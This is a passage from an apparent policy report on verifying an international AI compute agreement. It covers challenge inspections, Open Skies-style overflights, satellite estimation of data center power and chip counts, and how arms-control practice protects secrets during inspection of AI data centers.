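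A complete list of ordinary data centers would remove many false suspicions before anyone asked for a visit, which is another reason to list look-alikes above ten megawatts. Some owners could also clear themselves. Baker and colleagues point out that anyone can check the results of cryptocurrency mining quickly and with near certainty. If a mine's output accounts for the electricity it uses, little power is left for a hidden AI cluster.

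### What researchers conclude about finding undeclared clusters

Baker and colleagues rate inspections for undeclared clusters as only a supplement to stronger methods, and they rate satellite images and public information the same way. This is because inspectors need a suspected site before they can visit it, and they would struggle to identify a well-hidden one from images or public information. Developers are also getting better at training one model across many smaller clusters, and a visit to any one of them would reveal only part of the violation.

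They place more trust in tracking the chips. Verifiers would check the locations and owners of a random sample of chips, from manufacture to destruction, so that large numbers could not be diverted to a secret site unnoticed. This would work even if the chips were spread across many small sites, but existing chips would be a problem because someone would have to find out where they had gone.

The other methods they favour depend on people who know about the project. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. A secret project of that size would have many potential informants, and hiding the building would probably involve more people. However, Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how reliable these methods are, because a state could restrict the project to a small, vetted group. AI systems that take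 over engineering work would also reduce the number of people who need to know.

The study's conclusions concern thousands of chips used for several months. They rest on published research and 18 expert interviews. Nobody has tried these methods against a state that was hiding a cluster. The study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed.

Koopmanschap and Barten come closer to giving a minimum detectable size, concluding that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, if nobody is hiding them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The figure depends on one open-source analysis, in which a computer program recognised every data center above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites because they have sources that public researchers lack.

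Deliberate concealment makes the estimate far less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They also try to set an upper limit by counting chips. Of about 20.2 million leading AI chips produced, researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Many of the rest can probably be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. That limit is not very reassuring, because a million chips is four times the capacity of the example campus, or enough for 100 clusters of 10,000 chips.

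Under a reporting threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents per site, a state would have to list a site with 5,000, but these findings mean that other states could not count on noticing if it didn't. As chips improved, sites with more computing power could go unnoticed. If performance per watt rises about 1.6 times a year, the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, a site just below ten megawatts, which could hold about 10,000 H100-equivalents today, could hold about 41,000 in three years.

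Better control of new chips would make the search easier. If every new chip went to a monitored site, verifiers would only have to find chips made before the agreement began. Challenges would then be useful mostly in the first year or two, and the CFE Treaty's six challenges in the first 120 days would be a better model than its later rate of six a year. Koopmanschap and Barten class challenge inspections as a method for policing monitored sites, not for finding hidden capacity. That seems too narrow, because a challenge can settle a suspicion about an unlisted building, though other evidence has to raise the suspicion first.

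### A whole area or a single building

A right to inspect an area suited the CFE Treaty because tanks can move. Tanks reported in a forest might be several kilometres away by the time inspectors arrived, and a team could see a good deal by driving or flying around. AI clusters stay in one building while they are working, and inspectors can learn little about them from the street. In a city, 65 square kilometres could contain tens of thousands of buildings, most of them owned by people or companies with no connection to AI.

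A right to inspect a named building would be much less intrusive, and the inspected state could more easily prepare the owner and protect unrelated secrets. But inspectors would need the exact address, and could miss a cluster next door, as nuclear inspectors missed secret work in Iraq. The right could usefully extend to any neighbouring building that shared the named one's power connection, cooling plant or operator.

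If evidence pointed to an industrial estate with ten possible buildings, an area right would also let inspectors check them all with one challenge. At two hours per building, three groups could check up to 36 buildings in the 24 hours the CFE Treaty allows. A request for the whole estate would also help protect a whistleblower, because it would not show which building the person had reported.

The best choice is probably a smaller area with named buildings inside it. A treaty could allow an area of two or three square kilometres and let inspectors name and enter up to ten buildings there with a power supply above one megawatt. To cover stored chips, inspectors should also be able to enter buildings that shipping records connect with AI chips.

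Speed would also matter, because the CFE rules allowed up to 11 hours between naming an area and reaching it, long enough to remove many servers. Inspectors should therefore look at the fixed equipment and past electricity use as well as the chips, as they should at a listed site.

### Whether a state should be able to refuse

States have good reasons to want a right of refusal. Without one, a rival could enter a weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency's computer center by claiming to suspect hidden AI chips. Governments might then reject the agreement, or allow so few challenges that the right to make them would hardly matter. Refusal also lets the two sides try to settle the matter less intrusively, since the challenged state may be able to show that it has no undeclared cluster there without letting anyone inside.

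The objection to challenge rights is that a cheating state will refuse inspection of the site where it is hiding something. The CFE Treaty made refusal easy, because a refused request did not count against any quota and the rules were vague about what assurance the refusing state had to give instead. A state could at least open some hangar doors to show that it was not hiding tanks. A promise that a windowless building contains no AI chips is worth little, because other states have no easy way to test it.

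A refusal still provides some evidence, and it provides more if honest states seldom refuse. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a building hides a cluster, and that a state hiding one would refuse inspection 90 percent of the time. If honest states refuse 20 percent of requests, a refusal raises the chance of a hidden cluster to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33 percent. If they refuse only 5 percent, a refusal raises it to 67 percent. Honest states that refuse out of habit therefore make it easier for a dishonest state to hide a cluster.

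A compute agreement could limit each state to one or two refusals a year. Within a few days of each refusal, the state would have to offer a substitute strong enough to settle whether the building held a large cluster. For example, it could hand over a year of electricity records or let inspectors from a neutral country enter instead. It could also cut the building's main power supply while inspectors watched the substation, which would stop any large cluster inside but not prove that there was none. If the substitute did not settle the question, the challenging state could ask again, and the other state could not refuse.

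The agreement should also specify what happens if a state still keeps inspectors out. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty can define a failure to cooperate as a violation in itself, and that in nuclear non-proliferation practice it can be treated as a sign of a more serious one. For ambiguous cases, they suggest steps of increasing severity, from requests for clarification and focused investigations to temporary shutdowns of AI clusters and partial penalties. Under a cap, one partial penalty could be to count the closed building as full of AI chips. If the building had a 20-megawatt power connection, other states would add about 17,000 H100-equivalents to the state's total until inspectors could see inside, based on Omaha's present ratio of H100-equivalents to megawatts.

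## Overflights and satellite observation

A state can observe many places from the air in one day without entering any of them. The *Treaty on Open Skies* (1992) let its members observe each other this way and did not require them to list any sites. The observing state chose a route, which could pass over any point on the other state's territory, including airspace closed as hazardous. The aircraft only had to stay ten kilometres away from borders with states outside the treaty.

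### One Open Skies flight

A member had to give the state it planned to fly over at least 72 hours' notice before its team landed. The notice listed the airfield, the aircraft, the team and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. The other state had to acknowledge the notice within 24 hours and could insist on supplying the aircraft itself.

When the team landed, the hosts checked that the sensors were still covered, since the crew was not allowed to record anything on the way in. According to a treaty annex, *Quotas and Maximum Flight Distances*, the hosts then had up to eight hours to inspect the aircraft and could use X-ray equipment to look for hidden devices.

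The team also handed over its route. If it did so at 2 p.m. on Thursday, the hosts had until 6 p.m. to accept it or propose changes, for reasons such as bad weather or a closed airfield. The changes could not put any point off limits. If the two sides had not agreed by 10 p.m., the observing state could call off the flight without using up any of its quota. Otherwise the aircraft could take off no earlier than 2 p.m. on Friday and had to finish by noon on Monday, 96 hours after the team's arrival. It flew straight from one agreed point to the next and could not circle. People from both states were on board.

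After the flight, the crew sealed the film in front of both sides. If there were two original negatives, the state that had not supplied the aircraft chose between them. If there was only one, the observing state could keep it and the observed state could have a direct copy. Any other member could order copies. Both governments therefore had the same pictures and little reason to dispute that they were genuine.

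The annex gave each state a passive quota, the number of flights it had to accept each year. The United States had a quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus together. Germany, France, Britain and several others had 12 each, and Portugal had two. Actual use was far lower. The Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* reports plans for only four flights over American territory in the treaty's first year, and nine by the United States over other countries. The annex also limited flight distance, which in the United States was capped at between 3,000 and 4,900 kilometres, depending on the airfield.

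The treaty capped how sharp the images could be. Ground resolution is the smallest distance at which two objects still appear separate, so a lower figure means a sharper image.

| Sensor | Best resolution allowed | Use at a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Film cameras | 30 cm | Counting fans, generators and transformers |
| Video cameras | 30 cm | The same, with a live picture |
| Infrared scanner | 50 cm | Seeing which cooling units give off heat |
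| Sideways-looking radar | 3 m | Seeing buildings and construction at night or through cloud |

Every sensor had to be commercially available to all members. Until the end of 2005, states could use infrared scanners only if both sides agreed.

According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia still refused flights over Chechnya and within ten kilometres of its border with Georgia, and limited the length of flights over Kaliningrad. The treaty's ten-kilometre rule covers only borders with non-members, so it should not have applied to Georgia, which was a member. But Russia recognises two breakaway Georgian regions as independent states and treated them as outside the treaty. A data center agreement could make such disputes less likely by guaranteeing a view of every listed site, wherever it is.

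### Helicopters and satellites in the other treaties

The CFE Treaty let inspectors fly over a site by helicopter for up to an hour during a visit, but the inspected state could refuse flights at sites smaller than 20 square kilometres. The *Protocol on Inspection* also let escorts limit flights over sensitive points. The size minimum would exclude almost every data center. Even the Abilene campus covers only about 3.2 square kilometres. A compute agreement should drop the minimum, because inspectors could quickly count rooftop cooling units from the air.

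START and New START relied on satellites instead of aircraft. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) traces the promise not to interfere with the other side's national technical means to the first US–Soviet arms agreements of 1972. The treaties never defined that term, so neither side had to reveal what its satellites could do.

The promise was useful even without inspections. The US Senate never ratified the 1979 SALT II agreement, but Washington and Moscow observed its limits until 1986 and checked each other mainly by satellite and other intelligence. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia suspended its part in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits. Morić and Korda take this as evidence that remote monitoring can detect large violations. It is weaker evidence about small violations,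 or about objects as easy to move as servers.

For data centers, non-interference would bar a state from putting false roofs over cooling equipment or jamming radar satellites. Ordinary buildings would need an exception, since many companies put equipment indoors to reduce noise or protect it from heat. A workable rule would ban new coverings at listed sites unless the state first reported what was underneath.

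### What shows from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The cooling units are usually boxes with fans on top. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse. Most of these features are visible at 50-centimetre resolution, but counting small fans requires 30 centimetres or better.

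Construction is the easiest thing to track. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of only ten metres, but that is enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Analysts can buy a sharper image when something changes.

Satellite images can test an official statement, as a case from the United Arab Emirates shows. In October 2024, the company Khazna said it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, and satellite images supported this. In April 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished, and the Federation of American Scientists judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but a treaty partner would have had good reason to ask about the discrepancy.

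Aerial images also exposed extra equipment at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a hired aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Inspectors could check a declared number of turbines or cooling units in the same way, without entering the site.

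Heat can show whether a finished building is in use. Nearly all the electricity that servers consume turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to release outside. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to determine whether a data center is operating.

### From cooling units to chips

Epoch AI estimates power from the cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

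A model based on the specifications of hundreds of products estimates the capacity from the unit's type and size and the number and width of its fans. The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

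Results this close are unusual. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in only two cases, and its estimates matched very well in both. Its power estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of other available figures, such as those based on the number of chips. But it had adjusted the model using some of the same data, so this was not a fully independent test. It expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

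The model can also be badly wrong if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for the building. The model doesn't cover standard Amazon buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, because they have no obvious fans outside.

Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI had six estimates of total facility power for each building at Abilene, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. At Colossus, its cooling estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published figure was 300. Analysts also inferred that a third substation there could supply about 150 megawatts, because it was roughly as large as the second, which had that planned capacity. The local utility's figures later supported the estimate.

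Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. With 1,000-watt chips and an overhead factor of 1.74, a common value in its model, 300 megawatts would support about 172,000 chips. The image doesn't show which chips are inside, so unless a company has disclosed the chip model, Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

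This adds a second error that is often larger than the first. The table shows how many H100-equivalents an observer might attribute to the example campus from images alone. The middle column uses the campus's true IT power, and the outer columns use values that are off by a factor of 1.4.

| Chips assumed | 214 MW | 300 MW | 420 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| As efficient as Omaha's at present | 180,000 | 252,000 | 353,000 |
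| As efficient as those projected for Omaha in 2028 | 490,000 | 687,000 | 961,000 |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest. Images could therefore show that the campus had an extra building, or that an entry of 150 megawatts was probably false, but not that a state had left out 25,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total at present efficiency.

A declared list would make satellite images much more useful, because observers would know where to look and which chips to expect, and would only have to check whether the image matched the entry. States could also include the model and number of cooling units in each entry. Analysts would then avoid mistakes like the one at Fairwater, and could take each unit's capacity from the manufacturer's specifications instead of estimating it from fan width.

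### What stays hidden

Neither overhead images nor a visual inspection of the racks can show what the chips are doing. Without permits or company statements, it may also be unclear who owns a site, and it is often unclear who uses it. In its entry for Omaha, Epoch AI calls Google DeepMind's use of the site "speculative".

In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because the type, number and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that satellites can't see chips, but replies that analysts can still use images to verify construction and roughly estimate capacity. Both positions seem right, because images are good evidence about buildings, which take months to change, but not about chips, which an operator can replace in days.

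Public coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a range of 30 to 78 percent. Data centers below 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing. These gaps do not hinder observation of sites that a state has declared, because the list supplies their coordinates.

### Whether cooperative flights still add anything

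When states signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, few could get images with a resolution of 30 centimetres, which anyone can now buy. Morić and Korda report that two companies sell images they claim are equivalent to 15 centimetres after software processing, and that in 2021 a third company received an American licence to collect images at about 10 centimetres. The comparison isn't exact, because satellite companies usually quote the size of a pixel, while Open Skies inspectors measured the narrowest bar they could make out on a test target. Even so, ordinary photography is no longer a good reason to send an aircraft.

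Giving states without satellites access to imagery is also a weaker reason for overflights than it used to be. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. If each of the example state's 200 sites covered five square kilometres, one image of each would cost between $15,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars in total. Most governments could afford that several times a year.

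A flight program would be slower. If the sites lay 100 kilometres apart on average along the best route, a flight of 4,900 kilometres could pass about 49 of them. Four flights, as many as the United States expected in the treaty's first year, would cover nearly the whole list once. Each flight would require certified aircraft, trained crews and several days of work for both governments.

Thermal images are the best technical argument for flying. The smallest detail *d* that a lens can separate is roughly

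*d* = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / width of the lens

Thermal radiation has a wavelength of about ten micrometres, some 20 times that of visible light. To separate objects half a metre apart from 500 kilometres up, a satellite would need a mirror 12 metres wide, almost twice as wide as the James Webb Space Telescope's. A satellite with a one-metre mirror would blur together the heat from objects less than about six metres apart, such as neighbouring fans. An aircraft at five kilometres needs a lens 12 centimetres wide for the same half-metre resolution.

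A sharp thermal image could show, for example, that half the cooling units at a supposedly empty data center were hot. It would be less reliable as a measure of power, because evaporative towers carry away much of their heat as water vapour and can release a lot of it without looking very hot. The operator could also reduce the load before the aircraft arrived, since under Open Skies rules it would learn the route at least 24 hours in advance. Satellite passes are also predictable, but the operator would find it harder to plan around many satellites belonging to different companies.

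The best political argument for overflights is that both sides share the images. A government that accuses another on the basis of its own spy satellites may have to keep the pictures secret, and the accused state can dismiss them as fabricated. Commercial images avoid the secrecy problem, which is one reason Morić and Korda favour them. They only partly address claims of fabrication, because an accused state can still say that the company altered an image or that a rival government pressured the company. After an Open Skies flight, each state could have either an original or a direct copy of one that the crew had sealed in front of both sides. A compute agreement could get some of this benefit more cheaply if both sides ordered the same satellite image from two companies in different countries.

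Flights also raise fears of espionage. The cameras could record up to 50 kilometres on either side of the route, so a flight to a data center would photograph any military base nearby. When Russia asked in 2016 to use digital cameras, some critics thought it would gain more precise intelligence, while others replied that every member could buy the images anyway. An agreement on data centers could require the crew to keep the sensors covered except within two or three kilometres of a listed site. This would protect most military bases, but the flights would then not help find undeclared clusters.

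Regular aircraft flights would be hard to justify for a list of data centers, except for thermal imaging. A small drone could do the imaging at a single site for much less money, but only with the host's cooperation.

### Preparing a site for remote viewing

Morić and Korda propose "cooperative technical means", in which states take active steps to help each other monitor compliance by satellite. National technical means require only that a state not interfere with such monitoring. The proposal responds to Russia's refusal to accept regular on-site inspections, and would let the United States and Russia keep limits on missiles and warheads without them.

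Their main example is a missile silo. The inspecting state picks the silo and a time window, and the inspected state opens the door while a satellite passes over. The inspected state can cover parts of the interior that the treaty does not concern. States could also paint codes on bombers that satellites can read. They could lay chains or compacted sand across the access roads to closed weapon stores, so that a radar satellite would detect that a truck had passed.

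Nobody has yet run such a system. Morić and Korda could not tell from the commercial images they examined whether the shapes inside a submarine's open launch tubes were missile canisters or protective seals. They acknowledge that a state could use decoys, and that satellites could not distinguish a real warhead from a dummy. Their claim that confidence would eventually approach New START's is a judgement. They make a fair point that inspections rarely uncover violations directly. A state's refusal to cooperate is often the better warning, and satellite checks give a state many chances to cooperate or refuse.

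Several of these measures could be adapted to data centers.

| Measure for nuclear weapons | Data center version | What it would show | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes on bombers | A code on each roof, with lines marking each operator's halls | Which building belongs to which entry | Paint doesn't show who really uses a hall |
| Opening a silo on request | Bright covers over the cooling units of idle halls | An upper limit on the power in use | Spare cooling units |
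| Chains or sand on access roads | The same at closed data centers | Whether vehicles have visited | Useless at busy sites |
| Cut-up bombers left in the open | Crushed servers left on a marked pad | Roughly how many servers the operator destroyed | The chips may be elsewhere |
| Drones supplied by the host and steered by inspectors | A thermal drone | Which cooling units are working | The host controls the equipment |

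The covers would probably be the most useful. Suppose operator D leaves the example campus, and the state reports D's 40 megawatts of halls in building 3 as empty. C still uses 60 megawatts there. The building has 12 cooling units of 10 megawatts each, so C needs six and keeps a seventh as a spare. The owner puts bright covers over the other five units, and the covered units can't release heat.

Analysts could count the covers in any satellite image with a resolution of about a metre. With seven units open, the building could not run much more than 70 megawatts for long. D's halls could therefore hide at most about ten megawatts of running equipment, or 8,400 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio, instead of 34,000. The covers would not prove that the halls were empty, since chips could sit there switched off.

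Other states could then use the drone to check the units that remained open. They would choose an hour at short notice, and the host would fly a thermal camera along a route they directed. If C had declared a load of 60 megawatts and all seven units were running hot, the other states could ask to see the meter readings. To make the images harder to fake, the drone could first fly over a plate heated to a known temperature, much as Open Skies crews flew over a test target to check their cameras.

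The chains and sand would work only at closed sites. Staff, suppliers and repair crews drive in and out of a working data center every day, and a van carrying servers leaves the same traces as any other van. Morić and Korda cite an estimate that loading one large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites that pass more often than that have a good chance of detecting it. But technicians could carry servers through a covered loading dock at any time, out of satellites' view.

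When a new tenant moved into D's halls, the state would give notice and the owner would uncover the units. If an image showed uncovered units and no notice had arrived, other governments could raise the matter the same day, using a picture that any of them could buy.

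## Protecting secrets and dealing with private owners

A rival can learn little from a code painted on a roof, but inspectors inside a building may see things unrelated to the agreement. Arms control negotiators faced this problem at every base they opened, and solved it by letting inspectors count the weapons while the hosts kept other things closed or covered.

### Closed doors and covered equipment

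Under the CFE Treaty's *Protocol on Inspection*, escorts could declare any equipment, building or place a sensitive point and keep inspectors away from it. They were supposed to keep such points few and small. They could also shroud individual pieces of equipment, with a tarpaulin for example, and refuse access to any container less than two metres in any dimension. The inspected state had up to six hours after a site was named to prepare for the team's arrival.

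In return, the escorts had to declare whether each sensitive point, shrouded object or small container held any tanks or other relevant weapons and, if so, how many and of what type. They then had to take steps to satisfy the inspectors that there were no more. At a hardened aircraft shelter, for instance, inspectors could look in from outside. If the escorts wouldn't let them enter, the inspectors could ask the hosts to bring the aircraft out.

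Escorts could also refuse inspectors entry to a building, or part of one, if every door into it was two metres wide or less. The protocol required no declaration in this case, presumably because a tank can't fit through such a door. The rule protected offices and communications rooms without any argument about what was in them.

### Counting covered warheads

New START inspectors had a harder task because they had to count warheads whose design was secret. The *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the hosts prepare the front of the missile in a closed room. Inspectors first checked that the room contained no other warheads, then watched or sealed the exits while the hosts covered each warhead out of sight. Each inspector could then look at the covered warheads for up to 15 minutes from no more than five metres away, and check the room again afterwards. Inspectors could also see the covers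 in advance and measure the rigid ones, which made it harder to hide two warheads under one cover.

If the hosts said that some other object on the missile was not nuclear, they had to show it, and could use a neutron detector. They measured the background radiation twice and took the average, *b*. The object passed if its own average count was no higher than

*b* + 4√*b*

With a background count of 100, the limit was 140. Inspectors learned that the object wasn't nuclear and very little else. They didn't measure the warheads themselves, and the hosts could put shields between the warheads and the detector.

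Both sides had to trust the detector. If the inspecting state supplied it, the other side could first buy or examine one of each model and partly dismantle the sets that arrived for use. The sets then stayed in sealed containers in a secure room that nobody could open unless both sides were present.

### What a data center's owner would want to hide

The most valuable secret in many AI data centers is a set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

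| Secret | How an inspector might learn it | Protection during a count |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Connecting a device to a server or taking a storage drive | No inspectors' electronics in the halls |
| Customer data | Reading screens, logs and labels | Screens off, customer names covered |
| Network layout | Photographing switches and cables | Covers over switches and cable trays |
| Security arrangements | Noting cameras, locks and guards' routines | A fixed route and a closed control room |

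Inspectors can count chips without any of this information. Even to check the links recorded in an entry, they would only need to see that a cable exists, not the detailed wiring that a competitor would like to copy.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might also check whether a data center is as secure as its operator claims. They note that it may be easy to confirm that a site can prevent chip theft, but harder to confirm the much stronger security that model weights need. Such an audit would show foreign inspectors where the defences were weak, so an agreement that only needs a list should leave it out. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no company in September 2024 met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

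### Replacing the two-metre rules

The CFE size rules would make a data center inspection worthless because they let escorts refuse access to small containers and rooms. A standard server rack is about 60 centimetres wide, so every rack would count as a small container. Escorts could also close off a room with a one-metre door, which can hold thousands of chips. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, because it would have to be a few centimetres to prevent a single chip from being hidden in an exempt space, and then hardly any room or box would be exempt.

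Power supply is a better test than door width. A room that can draw at most 20 kilowatts can run only about 17 H100-equivalents at Omaha's present ratio. An agreement could let operators keep inspectors out of any such room once the inspectors had checked its cables and circuit breakers from outside. Security offices and record rooms would normally qualify.

A power limit doesn't rule out unplugged chips. If the operator didn't need the room, inspectors could seal the door. New START teams carried 100 uniquely marked, tamper-proof seals. An unbroken seal at the next visit would show that nobody had taken chips out to use them. For rooms in daily use, an inspector from a neutral country could look inside and report only whether there were any chips.

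The covered-warhead procedure could be adapted for checking servers:

1. Inspectors choose a server at random and follow it to an empty room that they have already checked.
2. They seal or watch the exits while technicians remove the storage drives and cover any parts that are secret.
3. They look at the chips and read the serial numbers.
4. They check the room again for hidden chips.

Switching off the server clears the weights from the chips' working memory, so the storage drives are the main thing to remove. This procedure wouldn't expose convincing fakes, so inspectors would also need to run the cryptographic identity check on some running chips. The tool for this check should display only "valid" or "invalid", and both sides could examine it in advance, as they did the neutron detectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a similar way to monitor chip use, in which an auditor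 sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of its work.

Operators could also avoid handing over a full list of serial numbers. Before a visit, operator A on the example campus could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each entry in its file, a short code calculated from the serial number and a secret random number. Inspectors couldn't work out the serial numbers from the fingerprints, but if A later changed an entry, it would no longer match its fingerprint. If inspectors sampled 299 servers, the number needed for a 95 percent chance of catching fraud affecting 1 percent of servers, A would reveal 2,392 serial numbers, less than 3 percent of its total. However, inspectors would rarely notice one chip listed at two sites. A neutral body could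 hold the complete files and search them for duplicates.

Some halls may be too secret even for this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that sensitive facilities could have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Suppose operator D on the campus worked for an intelligence agency and declared 34,000 H100-equivalents in a hall that inspectors could not enter. Inspectors could read a sealed meter on the hall's 40-megawatt supply, but that supply could run about 92,000 H100-equivalents if the chips were as efficient as those projected for Omaha in 2028. The meter would therefore set an upper limit nearly three times the declared figure, and the parties would have to decide how many such halls to allow.

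### When proof of compliance exposes a weakness

Covers and sealed rooms limit what inspectors learn, but the remaining access may still reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating without giving the inspecting state too large a military advantage. If no level of access does both, the states will not reach an agreement, even though it would save them both money.

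In their model, one state may secretly arm while another monitors it. In each period, the secret programme succeeds with probability *s*, and everyone immediately knows if it does. Otherwise, monitoring detects it with probability *d*. If future gains count almost as much as present ones, the state will comply when

(*s* + *d*(1 − *s*)) × value of the deal ≥ *s* × gain from new weapons − cost of arming

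The value of the deal is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war. Suppose this value is 10, the gain from new weapons is 40, the cost of arming is 0.5 and *s* is 10 percent. The right side is then 3.5, so monitoring has to detect a secret programme at least 28 percent of the time. If satellites would detect it only 20 percent of the time, the states need inspections. But inspectors may also find out where the other state is vulnerable, and if they learn enough, their government may do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting those weaknesses.

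Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. Many of the disputed visits were to presidential palaces and to the security service that guarded Saddam Hussein and had also hidden the weapons programmes. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

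Coe and Vaynman's historical cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Other scholars consider domestic politics the greater obstacle to arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful mainly because inspections really do risk exposing secrets. This explanation seems too simple, since a government can object to inspections for several reasons at once. But the Iraqi case shows that refusing access is not proof of cheating.

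In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 military technologies to find which make the problem worst. They consider how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use each technology. Tanks and other armoured vehicles are easy to distinguish but widely used, so the CFE Treaty limited inspectors' time and the area they could access. Vaynman and Volpe found almost no agreements covering technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, a category they call the "dead zone". They expect AI to belong there because the difference between military and civilian systems will be in software that states won't want to show. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess.

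This argument is strong against an agreement that bans military AI but allows civilian AI. It is weaker against a list of chips, because if a cap applies to every AI chip, inspectors don't have to find out whether a bank or an army is using it. They still have to enter buildings that may serve both, so the risk of exposing secrets remains. A general cap would also restrict ordinary businesses, which makes it less attractive to governments.

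Daley (2026) argues in the essay *Proving the Negative* that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Software that can find a forbidden training run in a data center's records can also reveal how often a company runs experiments, how reliable its machines are and how quickly the state could mobilise its computing capacity. A rival could learn even more by analysing the same data later with better software. A state that expects this will share less. The other side will then be less sure of compliance, and its domestic critics will demand more access, which will give the first state even more to fear.

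Daley's remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring so that the inspected state can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He points to recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state. He also acknowledges that monitoring can't create a shared interest in restraint. The cycle of suspicion he describes is plausible, though the essay offers no evidence of how often it happens.

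One of Coe and Vaynman's cases suggests that better technology can also help. Talks on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, first stalled partly because both sides feared espionage. The United States then proposed inspections at only one missile plant and a sensor at its exit. The sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, but not the technical details of permitted ones. This limit on what the sensor collected made agreement easier. Tools for checking chips should likewise collect little beyond the one fact they are meant to check.

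### How much a bare list gives away

Daley's main example is an agreement on large training runs, for which monitors might want to see network traffic, chip use and the training work itself. A list that confirms only each data center's location and size reveals much less.

| What other states confirm | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|
| Location and IT power | Little about large commercial sites, much about secret government ones |
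| Number and type of chips | Total capacity, old equipment and shortages |
| Connections between halls and sites | The largest cluster that could train one model |
| Work done by the chips | Training methods, schedules and customers |

For a site such as Omaha, the first row adds almost nothing to what Epoch AI has worked out from satellite images and permits. Even the second row doesn't expose weights or customer data. This is a good reason to begin with a list and monitor workloads only once both sides trust the tools.

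Even a bare list can do harm by revealing weakness. Coe and Vaynman describe how Britain opposed inspections between the world wars partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A state could likewise fear revealing how few chips it has. If its rivals believed it had 4 million H100-equivalents and its list showed 2 million, they might press harder in a crisis or decide that they could win a race. Frequent updates would also show them when deliveries had failed.

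States could report capacity in ranges to limit this. Operator A's capacity might appear as "100,000 to 150,000" instead of 126,000. That range is precise enough for reassurance and early warning, but under a cap, a possible error of tens of thousands at one site would be too large. States have also accepted more revealing exchanges when both sides had to take part. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the parties to START shared almost all the data that missiles transmitted during test flights and supplied any equipment needed to play it back.

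### Who may see the list

Under the CFE Treaty, states could not publish information from inspections unless the inspecting state expressly consented. This rule did not let the inspected state block publication of its own secrets. For data centers, publication should require the consent of both states, and the inspected state should consult the operator before agreeing.

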